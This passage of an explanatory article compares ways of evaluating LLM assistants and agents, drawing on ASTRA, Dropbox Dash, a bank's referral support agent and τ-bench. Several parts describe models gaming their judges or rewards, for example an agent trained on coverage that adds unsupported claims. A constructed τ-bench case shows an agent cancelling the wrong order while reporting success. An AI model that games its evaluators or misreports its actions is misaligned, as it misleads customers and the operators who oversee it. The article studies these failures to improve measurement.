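ASTRA's revision loop did not correct the wrong diagnoses. On the 674 tickets that went through every round, average accuracy fell slightly, from 2.72 in the first draft to 2.63 in the last. Accuracy rose for 16.2% of these tickets and fell for 24.8%. Technical depth dropped from 4.36 to 3.83, mostly in the first revision. Completeness rose from 4.26 to 4.36.

Javaji and colleagues explain that the judge inside the loop measures whether a report covers all the expected topics with evidence. It has no access to the engineers' diagnosis, so it can't check whether the report names the right cause. When prompted by the judge to broaden coverage, the writing model tended to replace error codes and settings with general explanations. The extra rounds also couldn't supply evidence that the agents' sources lacked.

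The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test a loop with different criteria. Besides coverage, the judge's criteria included a specific cause and identifiers that the agents had found. Whatever the reason, the first drafts had a higher overall score than the final reports, 4.24 against 4.12. A team that watched only the loop's own scores could not have noticed this.

### One judge and no engineers

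The results for ASTRA depend on a single LLM judge, GPT-OSS 120B, and Javaji and colleagues have not yet compared its scores with engineers' ratings. The same model also writes the reports, and language models may favour their own text. For this reason, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models reason about cloud faults, uses a different model as the judge.

A second judge might have given quite different scores. Tian and colleagues had two models grade the same GALA+ reports on how well the evidence supported them. For the online shop's faults, Qwen3's scores averaged 1.8 out of 5 and Llama 4's averaged 5.0. Tran and colleagues chose not to use LLM judges, partly because their scores can vary between runs and partly because general models may lack specialist knowledge.

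ASTRA's exact accuracy is therefore uncertain. But its judge's instructions were lenient, so the low score is less likely to be just the result of strict marking.

### Scoring the diagnosis separately

Other researchers score diagnoses so that good writing can't make up for a wrong one. The rubric in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives no marks for explaining a cause unless the answer names at least one correct component. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* scores a fault's location and type separately, and counts a diagnosis as correct only if both match.

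Tian and colleagues use a checklist of yes-or-no questions, based on suggestions from eight reliability engineers and four language models. Each question is easy to interpret, but they combine the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and average those scores. A wrong component could go unnoticed in the average, as it does in ASTRA's.

If passing required an accuracy score of at least 3, at most 59.9% of ASTRA's reports would pass. If it required at least 4, at most 11.7% would. The lower threshold may be enough for an engineer who wants a starting point for an investigation, but someone about to replace a part needs the report to name the right one. Applying either threshold requires the engineers' final diagnosis, so a team can use it on solved tickets to measure how often the assistant is wrong, but not on new tickets whose cause is still unknown.

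## Dropbox Dash: high scores beside invented file names

Engineers usually find out what caused a fault and can then compare the assistant's report with their own, but a company's search assistant gets many questions that nobody else ever answers. Dropbox Dash is one such assistant, and connects to a company's files, messages and other work apps. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, so the quality of an answer depends heavily on which documents the search finds (Meyerzon, 2026, *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*).

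### What the team saw

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how the Dash team first ran quick checks with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and the cosine similarity of embeddings. The team saw high ROUGE scores for answers that cited no source and strong BERTScores for answers with hallucinated file names. Other answers were fluent and neatly formatted but had a factual error in the middle of a paragraph.

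ROUGE-L can give a high score to an answer with a missing citation because the citation makes up so little of the text. Suppose a reference answer has 38 words followed by a citation that counts as two tokens. An answer that repeats the words but omits the citation has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.97. If the reference has no citation, the same answer scores 1.00, and adding a correct citation would lower the score to 0.97.

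BERTScore probably misses invented file names for much the same reason it misses wrong order numbers. A language model tends to invent a plausible name, such as "Q3_budget_final.xlsx" when the real file is "Q3_budget_v2.xlsx". The tokenizer splits both names into pieces, and most of the pieces match.

Kulkarni and colleagues call such failures the norm for AI in production. They published examples confirming that high scores and invented file names occurred together in a real product, but no rates to show how often. They also gave no scores, so it is unclear what they mean by "high" and "strong". Braintrust, which sells the evaluation platform that Dropbox adopted, gives no rates either in *How Dropbox built an evaluation pipeline for AI search*.

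The scores did help catch the worst cases, in which the model had "drifted wildly". This fits the results of Sinha's detector, which easily recognised answers swapped between questions. Looking for very low scores is therefore an easy way to choose answers for review, even if some turn out to be correct paraphrases.

### Judges, gates and budgets

The team replaced the scores with LLM judges. Each judge receives the user's question, Dash's answer, the source material Dash used (when available) and, occasionally, a reference answer. It then works through a checklist that includes whether the answer addresses the question and whether the source material supports every factual claim.

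In a sample result, the judge gives an answer 4 for factual accuracy, 5 for clarity, 4 for formatting and 1 for citation correctness. It explains that the answer referred to a source that was not in the context. The average would be 3.5, which could hide the bad citation much as ASTRA's averages hid wrong diagnoses. Dropbox avoids this by keeping its measures separate and giving them different consequences:

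| Type | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean gate | Are citations present? Is the source present? | A failure stops the change |
| Scalar budget | Source F1 of at least 0.85; p95 latency of at most 5 seconds | A miss blocks deployment |
| Rubric score | Tone, formatting, narrative quality | The team monitors it on dashboards |

A boolean gate is a pass-or-fail check that can stop a release. The p95 latency is the time within which 95% of answers arrive.

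The gates apply to changes in the software, such as a new prompt or model, not to each answer before a user sees it. A change fails if too many test answers lack citations, so a change that occasionally produces an answer without one could still pass. The citation gate would also pass an answer that cites an invented file name, because it checks only whether a citation is present. The "source present" gate may catch this error, but Kulkarni and colleagues don't explain exactly what it tests.

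### Source F1

Source F1 measures how well the search step chose its documents. It uses the same formula as ROUGE-L, with documents in place of words:

$$\text{source F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{relevant documents retrieved}}{\text{documents retrieved} + \text{relevant documents in total}}$$

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieved. Suppose someone asks what the company decided about its office lease, and four documents are relevant.

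| Documents retrieved | Relevant ones among them | Precision | Recall | Source F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A budget of 0.85 would reject the first result and accept the other two. The second just passes, although one document is missing. If that document records that the company later reversed its decision, the answer will be wrong. Even when a search finds all four documents, giving a source F1 of 1, the model may misread them or invent the name of a fifth.

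Someone also has to decide which documents are relevant, and similar wording is not a reliable guide. At Dropbox, "diet sprite" is an internal performance management tool, so a document about soft drinks would be a poor result for that search. Dropbox uses another LLM judge to rate the relevance of documents from 1 to 5 (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026, *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*). The team tunes this judge against human ratings, and its first version disagreed with people 8% of the time, according to Clemm (2026, *Engineering VP Josh Clemm on how we use knowledge graphs*).

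People or a judge can label the documents for test questions in advance. Kulkarni and colleagues also mention alerts for a sudden drop in source F1 on live traffic, but they don't explain how they get labels for that traffic. A judge could rate the retrieved documents, which is enough to calculate precision. Recall is much harder to calculate because it also depends on relevant documents that the search missed, which may be among millions of others.

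### From a code change to live traffic

Whenever an engineer proposed a code change, a program ran about 150 test queries and returned the judges' results in under ten minutes. The queries covered important situations, including questions in other languages and questions that the available documents could not answer. Engineers ran larger tests before release. Braintrust says the full suite, which runs after engineers merge a change into the main code, has more than 10,000 tests.

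The larger suite is more likely to catch rare errors. If a change makes Dash invent a file name in one answer out of 100, there is about a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) that 150 random queries would produce no such answer, while 10,000 would produce about 100. The team chose the 150 queries to cover known difficulties rather than at random, but that helps less with an error nobody has seen before.

Because LLM judges also make mistakes, engineers manually reviewed 5–10% of the regression suite (the tests meant to catch new faults) for each release. Every few weeks, the team labelled a sample of answers by hand and compared the labels with the judges' scores. Many faults came from prompt edits. The team was surprised that changing a single word in an instruction could sharply lower citation accuracy.

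Finally, the system sampled answers to real users and scored them with the same measures. Dashboards showed medians over periods such as one hour and 24 hours, and a large enough shift set off an alert. The scoring ran alongside the user's request to avoid delaying it, so an alert could protect later users, but the person who asked might already have read the bad answer.

Medians are also a poor way to detect rare errors. If 5% of answers started citing invented files and the rest stayed the same, the median citation score would barely move. The share of answers that fail a check would be more informative. However, the team also examined low-scoring answers individually and found problems that its synthetic tests had often missed, such as poor retrieval from rare file formats. It added some of these cases to the regression suite.

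### No reference answer for a new question

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore can't score live traffic because they need a reference answer, and a new question has none. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, left reference-based scores out of their comparison of hallucination detectors partly for this reason. They argue that a deployed application can receive any input, so nobody can prepare a correct response to each one in advance. Their method asks a language model several times, typically five, whether an answer contains a hallucination, and uses the share of "yes" replies as the score.

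Friel and Sanyal work for Galileo, whose product includes this method, so they had an interest in the conclusion. But their argument doesn't depend on how well the method works. It doesn't apply to a fixed test set, where someone can write the reference answers beforehand.

Having people write the references afterwards for a sample of live questions would be slow, and privacy often prevents it. Dropbox limits human review for its relevance labels to internal data, and reviewers who can't read customers' files can't write correct answers to questions about them.

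Another option is to borrow the reference answer from the most similar stored question. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) examines this approach for a technical support assistant at Dell. The most similar question usually concerns a different support case or device, so a correct answer should contain different numbers and dates. Two LLM judges told to compare answers with such references marked all 50 correct answers in the test as both wrong and hallucinated. An overlap score would also penalise every number that rightly differs from the reference.

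Chhabra and colleagues instead told the judges to use the reference only as a model of the correct procedure and check the facts against the case in question. This removed all 50 false alarms, and the judges still caught at least 49 of 50 deliberate contradictions. But they caught only 20% of answers with a wrong procedure, such as a missing step. Borrowed references cause less trouble when the answer is the same for everyone. Of the 30 stored answers in Dell's collection, 23 were about general policy and mentioned no particular case.

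LLM judges may also give higher scores when they have no reference answer. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested LLM judges on the commands that three voice models sent to other software. The judges ranked the models in largely the same order with and without the correct command, but scored all three higher without it. A team that sets its pass mark on test questions with reference answers may therefore need a higher one for live traffic.

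### Checking identifiers with code

Code can check file names much as it checks order numbers, by looking up each one in the list of retrieved documents. The workplace chat service Slack has published more detail than Dropbox about such checks. Its AI features summarise conversations and answer questions, and their output has to link to the right people, channels and messages.

In *You Can't Improve What You Don't Measure*, a talk about his work at Slack, Bell (2024) describes automated checks that user, channel and message IDs are correctly formatted. A badly formatted ID breaks the link, however good the rest of the answer is. Bell also mentions answers that are right but cite the wrong message, which a format check can't detect.

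Slack now goes further and checks whether the person or item exists. According to a Slack help page, its assistant Slackbot can detect references to people and channels that don't exist, and links to missing files and messages. It replaces them with labels such as "User not found" or "Link not found". Unlike Dropbox's gates, this check changes the answer the user sees. Slack advises users to review the whole response carefully when such a label appears.

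Checking that a named person exists doesn't catch an answer that credits a message to the wrong colleague. In a 2025 talk (automatic transcript in Kazuya, *Delighting Slack users safely and quickly with Amazon Nova and Bedrock*), Bell said code can check the formatting of IDs and links. He put attribution accuracy, or crediting content to the right user or file, among the harder, subjective measures and called it a big problem for Slack. One change to how Slack presents messages to the model improved user attribution accuracy by 6%.

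Checking that the files Dash cites exist would catch "Q3_budget_final.xlsx" if the company has no such file. It would miss an answer that takes a figure from this year's budget but cites last year's, because both files exist. To find that error, a judge or a person has to open the cited file and look for the figure.

### Judging the whole trajectory

By June 2026, Dropbox's judges were examining the agent's whole trajectory, including its searches, the documents it selected and the steps that led to the answer. Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, argue that the quality of an answer also depends on how the agent approached the task. For example, an assistant may correctly quote last year's travel policy because it never searched for the new one. The answer reads well and the retrieved document supports it, but the error is visible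 in the record of its searches. Dropbox's agent can now also rename and organise files, as Horn (2026) describes in *How two engineer side projects became the agent taking action inside Dropbox*, so the final text has become an even smaller part of its work.

To calibrate the judges, people reviewed a sample of internal chats on five points: following the user's intent, relevance, tool use, following instructions, and choice of context. They also wrote down their reasons and assigned failure codes, such as "stale evidence" or "unsupported claims". Engineers can use these notes to decide what to fix, which they can't do from a single score.

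The team then used DSPy, an open-source tool that rewrites prompts and tests the new versions, in two stages:

1. DSPy adjusted the judges' prompts until their scores agreed better with the human labels.
2. It proposed new system prompts (standing instructions) for the chat agent. The team's software replayed past internal chats with each new prompt, the judges scored the results, and their scores and explanations guided the next proposal.

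In the first two weeks, this produced six candidate prompts, compared with five manual changes in the month before. After the new prompt launched, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%. The agent also used 5.4% fewer tokens and its average output was 9.8% shorter, so the drop in omissions did not come from longer answers.

These are relative figures without a starting rate, so a 26% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of answers to 14.8%, or from 2% to about 1.5%. Dropbox also seems to have measured the improvement with the same kind of judges it used to choose the prompt, and choosing a prompt this way can raise the judges' scores without helping users as much. Dropbox had already seen a related problem when it tuned its relevance judge. The optimiser copied keywords and usernames from the training examples into the prompt, which improved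 the scores on those examples but not on others. Ratings of new chats by people who don't know which prompt produced them would be stronger evidence.

The published results also concern completeness. Jumani and Meyerzon give no figures for unsupported claims or invented file names, so it is unclear how much the new system reduced the errors that BERTScore missed.

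## A bank's referral support agent: when the human reply is a poor reference

A company that has run customer support for years has thousands of operator replies to real questions, which it could use as reference answers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, found that such replies can be poor references even when they are correct. The researchers work for T-Tech, which built a support agent for a bank's referral programs. In these programs, a customer invites a friend and can earn a bonus if the friend takes up an offer. Customers ask, for example, why a bonus hasn't arrived or which purchases count towards it.

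The paper does not name the bank, but it is almost certainly T-Bank in Russia. T-Tech also published *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a newer version of a language model that T-Technologies (2024) announced as its own. Interfax's *TCS Holding changes name to T-Technologies* (2024) identifies T-Technologies as the bank's parent company.

The agent can look up a customer's applications and offers, and it can search the program rules. It then answers, asks the customer a question, transfers the conversation to an operator, or returns it to general routing if the topic has changed.

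### Checking the operators' replies

The team used a language model to split 2,760 past operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and compare each claim with the rules and customer data that the agent could access. The model fully verified 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had every claim verified and every question to the customer justified by the available data.

About 2,190 claims lacked full support. Roughly 1,130 were about customer data that was missing or incomplete in the agent's tools, such as the deadline for a particular bonus. Another 580 were about rules that the agent's documents didn't contain. The remaining 480 were about procedure, such as whether the bank can reconsider a decision.

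These figures probably overstate the problem, because the team had tuned the checker to flag too much. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of the gaps it flagged were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If the same rates held for all 8,680 claims, about 1,600, or 18–19%, would lack full support. Few of these claims seem to have been false, since a manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected.

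Editors used the gaps to repair the agent's documents. For example, one operator had told a customer that a status update could take 96 hours, and the checker could not find this rule anywhere, so an editor added it. Over several rounds of repairs, the share of checked items with full support rose from 60.0% to 75.9%, although the samples and the checker's instructions also changed between rounds.

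### How a correct reply can teach an invented one

Suppose an operator sees in an internal system that a payment failed and will go out again on Friday. The operator writes:

> your bonus was delayed by a technical fault and will arrive on friday

The operator's reply is true, but the agent's tools show only that the bonus is pending, with no mention of a fault or Friday. Supervised training on this reply makes the model more likely to produce the operator's words when given what the agent could see. The model can therefore learn only that a customer with a late bonus gets an explanation and a day, and it may invent both for the next customer.

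ROUGE would reward the same habit. If the agent writes "monday" instead of "friday", 12 of 13 words match, which gives a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.92. The honest reply "your bonus is still pending and i cannot see a payment date" scores 0.24. A better measure of meaning would not solve this, because the reply with the invented day is also closer in meaning to the operator's reply.

An obvious fix is to delete the unsupported claims from the references. Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite the operators' replies to keep only supported claims, then trained an agent on the result. According to an LLM judge, this agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% for an agent trained on GPT-5.5's complete demonstrations, including its searches. The rewritten replies may have lost the claims that answered the question. In the example above, removing the fault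 and the date would leave almost nothing useful. The researchers did not test whether the rewritten replies were still helpful, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Operators' replies also reflect personal preference. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes another T-Tech system, which suggested messages and other actions to operators. Operators rejected 9,370 suggestions in four days. Annotators reviewed a sample and estimated that 37.2% of the rejected suggestions had been acceptable. Often the operator had just softened the wording or added an optional check.

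### A reward based on claims

For the final agent, the T-Tech team used operator replies only as partial references. It trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO. For each past conversation, the model produces eight responses, LLM judges score them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Two of the scores apply the claim-level checks described earlier:

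- Precision *p* measures how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer.
- Coverage *c* measures how fully the answer includes the verified claims from the operator's reply.

Before bonuses and penalties, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c)$$

Suppose the operator's reply contains four claims, and the checker has verified all of them except the payment date. The agent's answer also makes four claims, all supported, including two of the operator's three verified claims. If we treat both scores as simple shares, *p* is 1 and *c* is 2/3, so the reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.77. If the agent also gave the operator's payment date without evidence, *p* would fall to 4/5, *c* would stay the same, and the reward would drop to 0.61. ROUGE recall would rise because the answer would share more words with the operator's reply.

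The 0.3 gives some credit to a supported answer that contains none of the operator's claims. An earlier version combined *p* and *c* as F1 does, which gave such an answer no credit. Replacing that formula while keeping the rest of the reward fixed lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. This rate is the share of text answers that the judge, GPT-5.5, flagged for an unsupported or distorted claim or for breaking a rule about replies, so it covers more than grounding errors.

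The team also trained agents with simpler rewards and tested them on 500 conversations that the bank's existing bot had failed to automate. The bot was a rule-based program that guided customers through fixed scenarios.

| Reward used in training | Hallucination rate | Addresses the customer's need | Replies with a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
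| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| F1 of precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |

Coverage resembles ROUGE recall, except that it counts claims instead of words. An agent trained on coverage alone had a higher hallucination rate than the original model, even when the target contained only verified claims. The reward encouraged the agent to include everything the operator might have said, without penalizing false claims. Limiting the target to verified claims lowered the hallucination rate by only about six percentage points, while adding precision to the reward more than halved it. In this test, unsupported claims in the references contributed less to hallucination than the lack of a penalty for additions.

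Precision alone had the opposite weakness, since it ignores omissions, and the agent trained on it addressed the customer's need least often. The figures for addressing the need also require caution because that judge does not check facts, so it can count a reply with an invented payment date as addressing the need.

### Failures that a precision score misses

A statement can be fully supported and still be wrong to send. For example, the agent's tools may show the inviting customer's bonus, but the agent must not disclose it to the invited friend. When the team combined the F1 reward with a penalty for breaking such rules, the hallucination rate fell from 26.7% to 17.2%.

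The team later replaced this general penalty with binary checks for specific failures. Professional assessors reviewed 674 answers, and the team turned their recurring complaints into 14 checks. It kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the agent's replies and flagged them significantly more often than the operators' replies. This is a safer use of operator replies, since they serve only as a baseline for how often people make each error, and no single reply has to be a model answer.

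With these checks and a separate penalty for missing the customer's need, the hallucination rate fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of responses that addressed the need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The team introduced all the changes together, so the effect of each check is unknown. The final version, which also penalized overlong or malformed output, had a hallucination rate of 8.6% and addressed the need in 71.5% of cases.

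Few of the remaining errors came from poor searches. When the researchers replaced the agent's search results with the correct passages in 207 conversations that required the program rules, the hallucination rate fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%.

GPT-5.5 judged answers in both training and the test, so the agent could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. The researchers therefore had three other models score the final agent and the supervised one, which was trained on GPT-5.5's demonstrations. All three rated the final agent better, but the share of answers they flagged varied greatly. Kimi K3 flagged 1.5% of the final agent's answers and 4.5% of the supervised agent's, compared with 8.6% and 13.6% for GPT-5.5. Repeated use of the same 500 conversations could also have made the results look too good, but the gap was similar on 500 later ones, at 7.1% against 11.2%.

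Human labels had problems too. When the team compared the judge with annotators on 1,025 answers, it found that the annotation software had corrupted some currency symbols. In 139 answers, the annotators had flagged an error that the agent never made.

### Closer to the template, less automation

Before settling on the final reward, Stoianov and colleagues tried to make the agent write more like an operator. They sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and wrote a template for each scenario, with an ideal answer and the expected order of its parts. The templates used placeholders for amounts and dates so that answers were not rewarded for containing another customer's details. An LLM judge scored how closely an answer followed the template's steps, level of detail and tone. The researchers then replaced coverage in the reward with a blend of this score and a score for addressing the customer's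 need.

The template-trained agent's answers did resemble the templates more closely than the final agent's. In a separate offline test, GPT-5.5 compared pairs of answers from the two agents and chose the one that better fitted the template. It judged every pair once in each order to reduce the effect of position. The template-trained agent won 74.2% of the 415 votes that were not ties (95% confidence interval 69.9–78.5%). On a second measure, which rated each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.494 and the final agent scored 0.389.

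On 1,500 other pairs, the judge's choices agreed reasonably well with the majority of three annotators. Cohen's kappa was 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

T-Tech then tested the agents on live traffic for nine days. The automation rate is the share of conversations closed without a human operator. A critical error is a serious mistake that professional assessors found in the advice. "Supervised" again means the agent trained on GPT-5.5's demonstrations.

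| | Supervised | Template-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: hallucination rate | 13.6% | 23.5% | 8.6% |
| Offline: addresses the customer's need | 80.4% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| Offline: replies with a text answer | 60.2% | 78.2% | 88.9% |
| Live: automation rate | 82.2% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Live: operator time per customer, compared with the old bot | −26.9% | −11.0% | −28.6% |
| Live: conversations with a critical error | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

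The agent that matched the templates more closely closed fewer conversations and saved far less operator time. Each agent served about 3,800 customers, so the gap of almost six points in automation is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result is only indirect evidence about BLEU and ROUGE, because the researchers did not compute either score for these agents. Their judge measured resemblance more loosely, allowing different wording and ignoring customer-specific details. If such a measure, checked against people's choices, can rank the less effective agent higher, a team has little reason to assume that counting shared words will work better. But BLEU might have ranked these two agents differently, and comparing one pair cannot show how often resemblance is misleading.

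The experiment also does not show that following a template reduces automation, because the two agents' rewards had other differences, both in their penalties and in how they combined precision with the other scores. The template-trained agent had a much higher hallucination rate and gave text answers less often, and either could explain why more of its conversations ended with an operator. A fair test of the template would change only that part of the reward.

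The other offline measures did not predict automation reliably either. The supervised agent gave the fewest text answers in the offline test but automated more live conversations than the template-trained one. GPT-5.5, which T-Tech also tested as an agent, had the highest automation rate, at 85.2%, despite a higher offline hallucination rate than the supervised agent. This may be partly because the offline test contained only conversations the old bot could not finish, and ended after a single response. By contrast, agents with better offline results also had higher customer satisfaction in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), a study from the digital bank Nubank.

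### Closed conversations and solved problems

The final agent went on to an eight-day randomised comparison with the old bot, with more than 17,500 conversations on each side.

| | Old bot | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Messages per conversation | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Customer wrote again within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Customer wrote again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
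| Customer wrote again within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Mean satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%, which is strong evidence that the new system reduced the operators' work. But the test compared complete systems, and the new agent also had revised documents, different tools and a new model, so the 17.5-point gain in automation does not isolate the effect of the claim-based reward.

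A conversation can also close without the problem being solved, as Stoianov and colleagues point out. The system that Borovkov and colleagues describe counted a conversation as automated if the customer didn't reply to it within a time limit, and treated any later message as the start of a new conversation. A customer who gave up in frustration would therefore have raised the automation rate. To measure resolution separately, trained evaluators scored samples of conversations from 0 to 100 without knowing how they had been handled.

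Repeat contact provides a partial check on the referral agent. If the agent had raised its automation rate mainly by closing conversations too early, more customers should have written again. Fewer did, which makes this explanation less likely. However, between the second and fifth days, the repeat-contact rate rose by 10.9 points for the new agent, compared with 8.6 for the old bot. Some customers may have accepted an answer at first and come back when the bonus still hadn't arrived, while others may have had a new question. The figures don't separate these two groups.

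Repeat contact also misses failures when the customer never returns. If the agent wrongly tells someone that a purchase doesn't qualify, the customer may believe it and lose the bonus. The conversation then counts as automated, with no repeat contact.

Satisfaction ratings added little. The slight drop was not statistically significant, and customers rated only about one conversation in ten.

### Similar automation, different error rates

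In the nine-day trial, the supervised and final agents both automated far more conversations than the old bot, and their automation rates were only about two percentage points apart. But when the assessors reviewed 800 conversations per agent, they found critical errors in about 25 of the supervised agent's conversations and 7 of the final agent's. The 95% confidence intervals for the two error rates (2.1–4.6% and 0.4–1.8%) do not overlap.

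Both agents were below the 5% limit that T-Tech had set for deployment. The agent with fewer critical errors happened to have the higher automation rate, but the automation rates did not show that the other agent made more than three times as many critical errors. The template-trained agent's automation rate was 3.6 points lower than the supervised agent's, yet the two had about the same rate of critical errors.

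The assessors also looked for factual claims, critical or not, that the agent's documents and tool results did not support. They found such claims in 5.0% of the supervised agent's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's. This difference is consistent with how the agents were trained. The supervised agent learned to reproduce GPT-5.5's answers and could repeat a fact from them without looking it up, while the final agent's reward fell when it did this.

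Stoianov and colleagues give a constructed example of an error the final agent could still make. The agent finds the rule that a status changes within 96 hours, but tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. The number appears in the source, so a program that checked only for unsupported numbers would pass the answer. The customer has no reason to write again for four days, so the 48-hour measure of repeat contact would probably miss the error too.

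Assessors found an error of any severity in 25.9% of the old bot's interactions and 9.3% of the new agent's. Most of the improvement came from a fall in actions unrelated to the customer's needs, from 17.1% to 1.5%. Unrelated advice rose slightly, from 4.4% to 6.6%, though this could be chance. A separate review of 722 conversation segments put the new agent's critical-error rate at 0.7%.

After the launch, the automation rate rose further, to weekly averages between 84.4% and 87.8% over four weeks. Over roughly the same period, assessors found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, and weekly satisfaction averaged about 4.1, compared with 4.38 in the earlier test. The mix of customers and the review samples may have changed, so these figures do not show that the agent got worse. But a team that tracked only the automation rate would have seen steady success and missed the errors.

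The results come from one company, one language and one narrow subject, and T-Tech trained only one base model. The checks for whether a reply is supported assume that the agent's documents and records are correct. The agent could only look things up, and had to transfer the conversation to an operator if a customer's problem required changing a record. Its low rate of critical errors is therefore weak evidence about agents that change records themselves.

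## Agents that change records: checking the result instead of the wording

Unlike T-Tech's referral agent, some agents can cancel an order, rebook a flight or change an address, so the customer depends on what the agent did as well as what it wrote. A program can check the agent's actions directly by examining the records after the conversation. Code generation researchers had already moved from comparing wording to testing results.

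### Programs that look right and programs that work

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes short Python programs from a description. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they wrote by hand. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct one.

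They also calculated BLEU for each program against a reference solution. For four randomly chosen problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably. Incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Suppose the reference solution is `return [i + 1 for i in l]` and we count each symbol as a token. The same line with a minus sign turns 1, 2, 3 into 0, 1, 2, so it fails a unit test on that list, but it has a BLEU-4 of 0.66. The line `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` passes the same test but has a BLEU-4 of 0.

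*VerilogEval* (2023) found a similar overlap for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Both papers plot only a few problems, so they don't show how much BLEU reveals about code in general. But a team that can run the tests has little need for BLEU, though a program that passes may still fail on an untested input.

### Booking references replaced by placeholders

Research on task-oriented dialogue kept BLEU for longer. In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) examined how researchers used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations in which people book trains or look for restaurants, hotels and sights. Before scoring a reply, researchers replace names and numbers with placeholders, so "your reference is AS5SBC8P" becomes "your reference is [reference]". Any other booking reference becomes the same text, so BLEU can't detect a wrong one. The researchers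 accepted this because they used BLEU to measure fluency.

They measured the content with two other rates:

- The Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last restaurant, hotel or train the system offered meets the user's requirements, such as a price range.
- The Success rate is the share in which the system also mentioned every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number.

These rates come closer to measuring what a user needs, but they also depend on placeholders. When a reply contains the placeholder for a train's ID, the program searches the database using the requirements the system has recorded so far. This can catch a system that recorded the wrong day, but not one that later fills the placeholder with the wrong ID. For a phone number, the program checks only that the placeholder is present.

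Researchers often merge the three figures, each out of 100, into one. *KRLS* (2022) gives the formula:

$$\text{combined score} = 0.5 \times (\text{Inform} + \text{Success}) + \text{BLEU}$$

A gain of five points in BLEU can hide a loss of ten points in Success. None of the three figures measures whether the system made the right booking.

### How τ-bench checks the records

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark from the customer service company Sierra, test agents in an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. The shop has four parts:

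1. A database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
2. Tools let the agent read or change the database, for example to cancel an order.
3. A policy sets out the rules. The agent must, for instance, describe a change and get the customer's agreement before making it.
4. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the policy allows only the return or the exchange. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money and to ask about both amounts.

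When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the required final state. Only one change is correct here: the return of the bottle from order #W2890441, with the refund going to a particular credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent fails if either the database or the required information is wrong. It can otherwise word its messages as it likes.

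The method works only if each task has a single correct final state, so the instructions have to specify details such as the payment method. To find ambiguities, the researchers ran each retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded.

### The right message about the wrong order

The following case is constructed, but the customer and order numbers come from the benchmark's data. James Li has four orders. Suppose two of them, #W3632959 and #W3638028, are pending, and he asks to cancel the first. The agent confirms the number with him, calls the cancellation tool with the second number by mistake, and writes:

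> order w3632959 is cancelled and the refund is on your gift card

| Order | Required status | Actual status |
|---|---|---|
| #W3632959 | Cancelled | Pending |
| #W3638028 | Pending | Cancelled |

Like the earlier reply about a refund nobody had issued, this message could match its reference answer word for word, and an exact check of its order number would also pass. An LLM judge could detect the error only if it also read the tool calls, but the database comparison fails the agent.

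In deployment, nobody has prepared the required final state for a new request. The operator could still have a program compare the order number in the tool call with the number the customer confirmed, and block the call if they differ.

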